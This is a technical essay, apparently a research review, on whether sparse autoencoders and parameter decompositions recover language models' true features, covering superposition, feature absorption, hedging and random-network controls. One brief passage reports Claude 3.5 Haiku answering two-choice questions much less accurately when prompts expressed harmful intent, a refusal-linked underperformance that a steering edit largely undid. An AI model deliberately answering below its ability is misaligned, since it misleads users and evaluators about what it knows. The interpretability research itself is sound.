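The fourth reason is a count. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from Goodfire that Linsefors co-authored, divide a network's weights into parts instead of its activations. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

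$$W \approx \sum_c q_c\, r_c^\top .$$

Each piece reads one direction, $r_c$, and writes one direction, $q_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find superposition. Training aims to divide the matrix so that each token needs only a few pieces and the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations whose removal would change the output most.

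Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about a quarter of them.

| Layer | MLP neurons | Live subcomponents (attention and MLP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,072 | 3,709 |
| 1 | 3,072 | 848 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 1,943 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 3,472 |
| Total | 12,288 | 9,972 |

The total includes the attention layers and is still below the number of neurons. In layer 1, 386 of the subcomponents belong to attention, which leaves 462 for an MLP with 3,072 neurons. When the method's capacity varied eight-fold across runs, the number of live subcomponents, counted by a slightly different standard, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost all of their latents.

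The same count suggests that the residual stream is crowded. Each subcomponent either reads from the stream or writes to it, so there are 9,972 directions in 768 dimensions, or about 13 per dimension. Many of these directions may relate to the same concept, so the number of distinct features could be much smaller.

VPD probably counts too few mechanisms. A subcomponent is live only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a mechanism that matters on one token in two million wouldn't count. Bushnaq and colleagues also noticed that some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one for each sign of their input. They describe a toy network in which 64 circuits share layers of width 21 and only one circuit is active at a time. VPD's objective wouldn't favor separating circuits that share the same neurons, so VPD could find eight pieces instead of 64. Olah, Turner and Conerly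 give a simpler example in which two features have opposite directions and the network has to double both, which it can do with one weight.

The decomposition is also incomplete. When the model runs with only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important on each token, its loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, compared with 2.71 for the original. The missing part could include many rare mechanisms, so the count is decent evidence that common computations don't outnumber the neurons in this small model, but weak evidence about rare ones.

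### More facts than neurons

Linsefors also considers the objection that language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons. Counting the bits needed to store facts makes this less surprising. Assigning one of F possible answers to each of F questions takes log₂ F bits per question, so a model needs at least about F log₂ F bits in total. According to *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), earlier experiments found that language models store facts at close to the best possible rate. One MLP block of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but 4.7 million weights. At one bit per weight, it could hold about 260,000 facts, or 85 per neuron.

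Storing many facts doesn't require a separate direction for each one. Twenty on-off features at right angles have over a million combinations, and each combination could stand for a different answer. Similarly, the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps with two facts by adding the same concept for both.

Storing many facts in one set of weights can make the facts interfere with one another. The simplest Hebbian memory represents each fact as a table of numbers and adds the tables together, so recalling one fact also brings up traces of others with similar questions. Garcia and colleagues used this idea to construct, without training, MLPs that store facts at the optimal rate, and showed that transformer blocks can use these MLPs. If trained models store facts in the same way, many facts overlap in their weights, even if each neuron's output is interpretable. Whether to call that superposition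 depends on whether a fact counts as a feature.

### Why counting latents is not enough

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, so an SAE with far more latents than the layer has dimensions is not direct evidence for superposition. Bricken and colleagues explain that they used more latents than neurons because they already believed that the MLP was in superposition.

Good reconstruction with few active latents doesn't prove that a network stores more features than it has dimensions either. For example, a round Gaussian cloud in a plane has no special directions. If 20 latents are spaced evenly around a circle, every point lies within 9 degrees of some latent, so using only the nearest one leaves on average 0.8% of the squared length unexplained. This dictionary has ten latents per dimension and reconstructs the data almost perfectly with one active at a time, even though the data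 has no features to find.

In 768 dimensions, covering every direction this way would take an impossible number of latents, so good sparse reconstruction shows that activations have some structure. But that structure could be a set of curves. For example, the ten latents that tile Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts describe one quantity in about six dimensions. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

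What would count is a list of more than m features that one can read back separately. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the number of readable features per dimension, for a stated readout, a stated distribution of inputs and a stated error. They measure the quality of each reading as

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-\hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a constant guess at the average. A second measure, the superposition benefit, compares the reconstruction with the best one possible at the same width without overlap. Researchers can already make this kind of count in toy networks. Prieto and colleagues' network with 800 dimensions, for example, stores about 5.7 readable words per dimension.

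The choice of readout matters a great deal. If the features are uncorrelated, the best linear readings of m numbers satisfy

$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le m,$$

because m numbers can account linearly for at most m features' worth of variance. The two features in one dimension reach this limit exactly, with 1/2 each. A linear readout can therefore recover at most 2m uncorrelated features to half their variance, and at most about 1.1m to 90%. Correlated features, like the months of the year, are an exception. Strong superposition of independent features would be nearly invisible to a test that uses linear readings alone.

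A flexible enough nonlinear readout can recover every combination of features, which makes any layer seem to store more features than it has dimensions. So the features on the list must not be combinations of one another, and the test needs texts in which each feature changes while the others stay the same. The readout should also be simple, such as one weighted sum and a threshold.

The permitted error has to account for how rare the feature is. If a feature is present on one token in a thousand, a detector that is right on 99.9% of tokens may be useless, because always answering "absent" is just as accurate. Researchers would have to report what fraction of the real cases the detector finds and what fraction of its detections are correct.

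Such a test would not need a complete list of the model's features. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so 769 features that pass the test would be enough to establish the premise, though the excess would be small. Rare features are difficult to test because collecting 1,000 natural examples of a property that occurs once in a million tokens takes about a billion tokens of text.

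## Do larger dictionaries settle on one concept per direction?

Larger SAE dictionaries pick up concepts that smaller ones miss, but they also divide and recombine concepts that the smaller ones already had, and nobody has found a size at which this stops. Researchers therefore can't yet get a list of a network's features by training larger and larger SAEs until the latents stop changing. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return an idealized set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. If they are right, a dictionary's exact size matters little.

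### Feature splitting

Base64 encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. With 4,096 latents there were three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more, a pattern called feature splitting.

There is decent evidence that the model itself makes some of these distinctions. The digit latent correctly makes another digit less likely to come next, since the tokenizer usually joins two adjacent digits into one token. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" more likely, and a finer latent for "the" in machine-learning text makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

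But this gives no natural place to stop. In a text on gravitation, "the" is more likely to be followed by "Lagrangian", and texts can be divided further by topic as long as different topics favour different words. One of the dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such latents might form a family with two parameters, the token and the context, which would describe them much more briefly. They also found that latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the refinement is not a simple tree.

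An SAE's loss can favour splitting a latent even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a property with only two values was spread over at least ten latents. Most of these were active on separate small sets of prompts with no obvious theme. So when a latent splits, researchers need to check whether the new latents affect the model differently, as the base64 latents do.

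### Why a sparse dictionary leaves gaps

Splitting does more harm when the general latent fails to fire on some inputs that have its feature. For example, "starts with S" is a parent feature, and "the word *short*" is its child, which never occurs without the parent. If their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$ for "short" and $w_1$ for other S-words.

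The obvious dictionary has one latent along each direction. On "short", both are active at strength 1, so the L1 penalty counts a total of 2. Now keep the first latent but replace the second with

$$u_2 = \frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This latent alone rebuilds "short" exactly at strength √2, which lowers the total from 2 to about 1.41. The total for the other S-words is still 1. The SAE's encoder can easily produce these strengths. For the first latent, it computes $\langle w_1 - w_2, h\rangle$, which is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". For the second, it computes $\sqrt2\,\langle w_2, h\rangle$, which is 0 on other S-words and √2 on "short".

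The parent latent now responds to every S-word except "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They also considered partial absorption, in which the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction. For directions of length 1, the total on "short" is then

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can therefore reach full absorption along this path without the loss ever rising.

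No other dictionary of unit-length directions has a lower penalty on these inputs if it rebuilds them exactly. By the triangle inequality, strengths that rebuild h satisfy

$$\lVert h\rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i a_i u_i\Big\rVert \le \sum_i a_i,$$

with equality only if every active latent points along h. The penalty is therefore lowest when each activation vector has a latent to itself. This applies to independent features too. A blue square costs 2 with separate latents for "blue" and "square" but √2 with a "blue square" latent. Small dictionaries have no room for many combinations, but large ones do. With unlimited latents, and an encoder that could tell all the cases apart, an L1 penalty would favour one latent per distinct activation vector. This is a serious problem for the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized list of features.

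TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but merging two latents frees one of the k places for another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a close variant of TopK. Their first toy SAE, which used an L1 penalty, recovered four features perfectly when they were independent but showed absorption when one depended on another. Even when the dependence was imperfect, with 5% of the child's occurrences coming without the parent, the parent's latent fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

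*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting. In both cases, the SAE turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. After absorption, the parent's latent stands for "none of the more specific categories".

These arguments describe which dictionaries have a low loss, but training may not find them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with nested features. None recovered the full dictionary or merged parent and child features as predicted, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

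### Testing latents on first letters

First letters make a good test because everyone agrees on the right answer. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of words, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream. They took the SAE latent most similar to each probe and compared how well the two detected the letter. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, but none matched the probes.

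In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. But this latent did not activate on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

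Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on that contribution. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average wrong letter's, by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by at most 0.5. Removing the "short" latent had no significant effect if the probe's direction was taken out of it first. This is strong evidence of absorption for this word.

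To measure how common absorption is, they counted words the probe classified correctly but on which the letter's main latents did not activate and a single other latent dominated. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the words the probe classified correctly. The rate rose with the number of latents and fell when more of them could be active at once. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some trained on small Llama and Qwen models.

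The 35% figure covers only first letters and depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, so it isn't an estimate for concepts in general. They think it is too low even for first letters, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents jointly encode the letter. The researchers also use a probe as the standard of comparison, and it may not match the model's own feature.

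### Dictionaries that are too small

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but makes another fault worse. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own. Suppose there is room for only one latent. The parent feature occurs alone with probability $q_1$ and together with its child with probability $q_2$. Let the latent's direction be

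$$u = \cos\theta\, w_1 + \sin\theta\, w_2 .$$

The best reconstruction of h along u leaves a squared error of $\lVert h\rVert^2 - \langle u,h\rangle^2$. Without a sparsity penalty, the best angle therefore maximizes

$$q_1\cos^2\theta + q_2(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2q_2}{q_1}.$$

So the latent tilts towards the child if the child ever occurs. With $q_1 = 0.2$ and $q_2 = 0.05$, its component along the child is 0.24 times its component along the parent, close to the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found when they trained such an SAE. They call this tilt hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it. The child never occurs without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent active more often.

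Hedging can also happen when features are merely correlated. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. When the features were independent, the latent's direction was correct.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to an existing SAE on Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If the old latents had been mixed with missing features, they should shift along the new latents' directions as those features get latents of their own. The old latents did shift more along those directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. The researchers also added a single latent to another SAE, and this latent learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most detected "rel", an attribute that web pages mainly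 use for such links.

Since absorption gets worse in large dictionaries and hedging in small ones, no choice of size avoids both.

### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. Adding a latent from a large SAE to a small one should improve the small SAE's reconstruction if the latent contributes something new. If the latent duplicates what the small SAE already captures, reconstruction gets worse because the SAE then adds the same thing twice.

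They did this with SAEs on GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary mostly improved it. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of these responded to "make sure" and had no equivalent in the smaller SAE. An earlier study also found latents for individual chemical elements that appeared only in a larger dictionary. So part of the hope is justified, because larger dictionaries do find concepts that smaller ones lack.

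Most of the remaining latents overlapped with old ones. Some were narrower versions of a single old latent, but others resembled several old latents at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in an SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" as a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the entries used to rebuild a latent's direction picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

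Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic. But their result is also compatible with "Einstein" being a single feature of the network. Related features can have overlapping directions, as "December" and "Christmas" do in Prieto and colleagues' toy network, and a meta-SAE might well find a shared part in such directions. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so its reconstructions miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs directions without testing how the latents activate or how they affect the model.

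### Agreement between training runs

If the features determine the dictionary, training the same SAE twice should give roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents one to one between the two SAEs in each pair to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

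| Study | Network | Latents | Shared between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Leask and colleagues looked only at decoder directions and the SAEs differ in other ways. But agreement also fell when Paulo and Belrose changed only the number of latents on Pythia-160M. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in the other eight.

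Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

Each run could still be learning a different part of one fixed list of features. If those parts were random, larger dictionaries would cover more of the list and agree more, but they agreed less. Agreement could still fall for a while if all runs learn the common features first and then differ in which rare ones they add. Consistent with this, the most frequently active latents in one run tended to appear in all the other runs, while the least active tended to appear in none. The results count against convergence at the sizes tested, but they can't rule it out at much larger sizes.

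The loss is also known to have many poor solutions where training can get stuck, and training for longer did raise agreement between runs. Replacing TopK with an L1 penalty raised it too, but the L1 penalty also favours absorption, so better agreement doesn't mean the latents are correct. Some reports of agreement are also misleading. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung of archetypal dictionaries, which have a reputation for stability. The runs that agreed had all started from the same point, and the design had no advantage when the starting points were independent.

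Shi and colleagues also report a more favourable result from Gerasimov and colleagues (2026). Latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, but together they lay in subspaces that recurred across runs. Different runs may therefore find the same subspace but different axes within it. In that case, the information is reproducible even though the individual directions are not, and a description of one such latent may not apply to any latent in the next run.

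### What remains unexplained

Larger dictionaries should also reconstruct activations with less error. If activations were sums of a finite list of sparse features, with no noise, a large enough dictionary could in principle reduce the error to nothing. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how the error changes with size. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

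$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317},$$

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. If the curve continued, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%.

Part of the error consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. Since those features are directions in h, a linear map from h should predict some of their contribution. Engels and colleagues therefore divided the error into the part that the best linear map predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, larger dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable part, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a fixed level of sparsity.

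The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could still learn than the linear part does, though the difference is fairly small. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. The nonlinear error still raised the model's prediction loss, roughly in proportion to the error's size. A stronger, iterative encoder barely reduced this error, so the SAE's simple encoder is probably not the main cause.

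This may be because activations contain a dense component that no sparse sum of directions describes well. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which SAEs trained on pure Gaussian data hardly improved with size, as one would expect of such a component. Concepts that lie on curves explain a permanent remainder less convincingly, since more latents can tile a curve ever more closely.

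The 18.6% may not be irreducible. Shi and colleagues point out that it comes from extending the curve beyond the sizes measured, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell a little as dictionaries grew. But larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that increasing size alone would reduce the error only slowly.

### Designs meant to fix these faults

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025. It orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries together, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on. If $\hat h_l$ is the reconstruction from the first $n_l$ latents, a general form of its loss is

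$$\sum_l \beta_l\Big(\lVert h-\hat h_l\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\le n_l} a_i\Big),$$

with every weight $\beta_l$ equal to 1 in the original version. If "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary has to rebuild "short" without its own latent. A gap in the parent latent would then increase the error.

This design reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, because the smallest dictionaries are also the most prone to it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder while hedging adds some, so they adjusted the weights $\beta_l$ to make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents.

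On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This weighting beat both a standard SAE and the original Matryoshka design on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, and on a measure of splitting. It did better on just one of two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, but both tests are weak evidence. Shi and colleagues report that a later audit recommended against using either, and that a dictionary of true directions with exact strengths had scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on one of them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso don't expect their method to remove either fault completely, because one weight per level can't balance every pair of features.

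Among later designs, *Tree SAE* (2026) is designed to learn the hierarchy of features, and *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a training term for consistency across samples to reduce splitting and absorption. Shi and colleagues object that the designer of a Matryoshka SAE imposes its hierarchy, so tidy levels in the dictionary don't show that the network uses the same levels. The objection is fair and may apply to other hierarchical designs too.

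### Several useful dictionaries instead of one true list

Another response is to stop looking for a single correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide the activation space, and expect that the categories can be divided further.

This is reasonable for splitting. The single latent in the small dictionary is enough if you want to know whether a model recognizes base64, but you need the finer ones to know why it avoids predicting two digits in a row. Both descriptions can be correct, just as a text can be about both mathematics and algebra. The reasoning is harder to defend when the category itself matters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" latent that splits into latents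 for commas, periods and question marks, even though the model's behaviour may depend on punctuation in general.

Absorption can leave a latent that detects words starting with S but misses "short". This is an error rather than a difference in granularity, because the latent is neither a coarser nor a finer version of "starts with S". Checking the words that activate it most strongly wouldn't reveal the error, since they all start with S. Chanin and colleagues worry about the same failure in latents that seem to track bias or deception. Finding such gaps requires examples that contain the concept but don't activate the latent, so the labels have to come from somewhere other than the dictionary.

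## Does the network use the directions that dictionaries find?

An SAE learns only from activations, so a latent can track a regularity in the text that the rest of the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses a latent's direction, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Much of the evidence for SAEs doesn't include this test. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, but a shorter four-level version is enough to sort most of the results.

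| Claim | For a latent labelled "this text is French" |
|---|---|
| Decoding | One can tell from the activations whether the text is French. |
| Identification | The latent's direction is the one along which the network stores "French". |
| Replacement | The network behaves about the same when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. |
| Intervention | Raising the latent makes the network write French, and removing it makes French text harder to predict. |

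The later claims bear more directly on use, but they don't guarantee that the dictionary has identified the network's features. The SAE with diagonal latents, for example, would pass any replacement test, although none of its latents lies along a feature. Intervention can also succeed with the wrong direction. Suppose a latent's direction u has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the network's direction w for French, an angle of 53 degrees. Adding 10u to the activations raises the reading of French by 6, as adding 6w would. The part of u perpendicular to w may have side effects, but the network could still switch to French.

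### A one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made the first detailed case for SAE latents, using dictionaries they trained on a one-layer transformer. One author rated a mix of 162 latents from the 4,096-latent dictionary and neurons from the MLP layer, without knowing which were which. The examples the author saw ranged from weak to strong activations, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have just one if you see only its strongest responses. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons.

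One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of languages, so examining individual neurons would not have revealed an Arabic detector. These results are evidence that Arabic script can be decoded from the network's activations.

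When Bricken and colleagues then subtracted the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding the latent at its maximum made the model produce text that fitted the interpretation. The SAE's training included no information about how later weights use the activations, so it hadn't forced this agreement between what activates a latent and what the latent does. The agreement also held for other latents. Given only a latent's description, a language model was right 74% of the time about which tokens the latent makes more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% by chance.

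They also replaced the MLP layer's output with the dictionaries' reconstructions of it. Reconstructions from the 4,096-latent dictionary avoided 79% of the increase in loss caused by removing the output entirely, and those from the largest dictionary avoided 94.5%. These figures may overstate how well the dictionaries work, because rare features have little effect on average loss.

This is good evidence that the model uses some of the directions, but the setting was favourable. In a one-layer model, the output depends almost linearly on the latents, so the effect of changing one is unusually easy to predict. The latents examined most closely, for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, were also chosen because a simple program can recognize those kinds of text.

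### From one layer to production models

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it far above its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. Other latents responded to security flaws in code, deception and flattery, and turning them up changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. For the latents shown, these results provide evidence from intervention. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the published cases were selected successes, and Templeton's team tuned the strengths by hand.

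A later experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Shi and colleagues also describe, had a better control. A classifier learned to recognize people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it relied on gender. In the small language model Pythia-70M, 67 latents influenced the classifier. A person read their descriptions and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group it classified worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised this accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%. The person could use the descriptions to predict which changes would help, as the intervention claim requires. The experiment didn't compare the latents with a single direction fitted to gender, so the same repair might have been possible without a dictionary.

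Single latents can also have large effects in newer models. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but got 48.1% right when the prompts expressed a harmful purpose. Turning down one latent associated with refusal raised its accuracy to 93%. The researchers didn't report a broad test of the change's other effects.

Recent dictionaries cover more of the computation, but still leave much of it out. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 10 million latents, spanning all the layers of an 18-layer model, to trace how the input influences the output. They found that 61% of the weighted influence ran entirely through latents, while the other 39% passed through reconstruction errors at some point. Their replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly on each prompt, but only because they add these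 errors back in, so the match doesn't show that the latents alone are enough. In case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers felt that this kind of tracing gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Dictionaries for random networks

If a test gives an SAE a high score on a network that has learned nothing, the score can't be evidence that latents reflect learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked for this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the architecture, the text and the SAE training procedure the same, but replaced the network's weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. They did this both with and without replacing the trained word embeddings. They also tested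 the models with their original, untrained weights.

The main measure was how well descriptions of latents predict their activity. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate it. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. On the smallest model, descriptions worked less well for the random networks. This fits an earlier control in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer. The resulting latents mostly responded to single tokens or to contexts that made little sense.

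Random networks probably do well because even random weights give different tokens different vectors. A latent that responds only to the token "span" is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, and stayed low in random networks. But it was also high when they fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a wide spread isn't enough to show abstraction.

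The check succeeds more clearly when researchers know what the network should represent. Shi and colleagues describe Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 study of transformers trained on chess moves. The best dictionaries could reconstruct the board position with a score of 0.85, using latents that reliably indicated properties of the board. Dictionaries trained on a random network scored 0.01. The dictionaries therefore found something the network had learned, but they missed some of what linear probes could decode, since probes on the trained network scored 0.98.

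Heap and colleagues show that a high average description score doesn't prove that latents take part in learned computation. A random network's output is useless whatever its latents look like, and a score based only on activations can't detect this. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks, and their results don't show that.

### Directions that stay near a random start

Another control keeps the trained network but restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with either the latents' directions (the decoder) or the encoder fixed at random values. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They still trained the other parameters and kept the data and settings the same.

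The table gives results for one layer with about 160 active latents per token. Probing accuracy is the share of texts classified correctly using one or five latents, and guessing gives 0.50. The editing score is from *RAVEL*. For example, it tests whether replacing some latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" changes only the country the model names.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
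|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents were nearly as accurate when directions were kept near their starting values (0.88) as with full training (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the table shows that full training still improved some results. With five latents, the fully trained SAE scored 0.35 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the SAE with nearly fixed directions. Across layers and models, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

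The results also depend on which part of the SAE each test uses. Probes and descriptions depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with only its decoder fixed can still learn most of what they measure. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate.

Even the directions had more freedom than "near a random start" suggests. Let $u_0$ be a latent's starting direction and w a feature's direction at right angles to it. Then

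$$u = 0.8\,u_0 + 0.6\,w$$

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, yet its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that practically no feature is likely to lie within the permitted distance of a starting point. This is true, but a latent can still turn a long way towards one, and as the steering example showed, a similarity of 0.6 can be enough for an intervention to work. Their stricter runs are harder to explain this way. With a limit of 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31, but the editing score was still 0.68.

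Trained directions do outperform random ones under a more demanding intervention. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues (2025) tested on this task whether changing a few latents could reproduce the effect of swapping in activations from a different sentence. According to Shi and colleagues, a dictionary with fixed random directions did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. The editing test in *RAVEL* may be easier because its procedure learns which latents to swap and could combine many imperfect ones.

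Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known directions, using artificial data built from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one popular kind of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE matched 99.9%. With realistic differences in frequency, TopK fell to 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common features. The test is hard, though, because the data has only 100 dimensions, and the sparse-recovery formula k log(d/k), with k = 20 active directions out of d = 3,200, gives about 101 even before multiplying by its constant.

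### Variance is not influence

Explained variance was the measure that most reliably favoured the fully trained SAEs, but the network doesn't always use the parts of an activation that vary most. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance at one site. Changing the activation along that direction affected the output only at the first token. An SAE that was also trained to preserve the network's output used only two latents for that direction.

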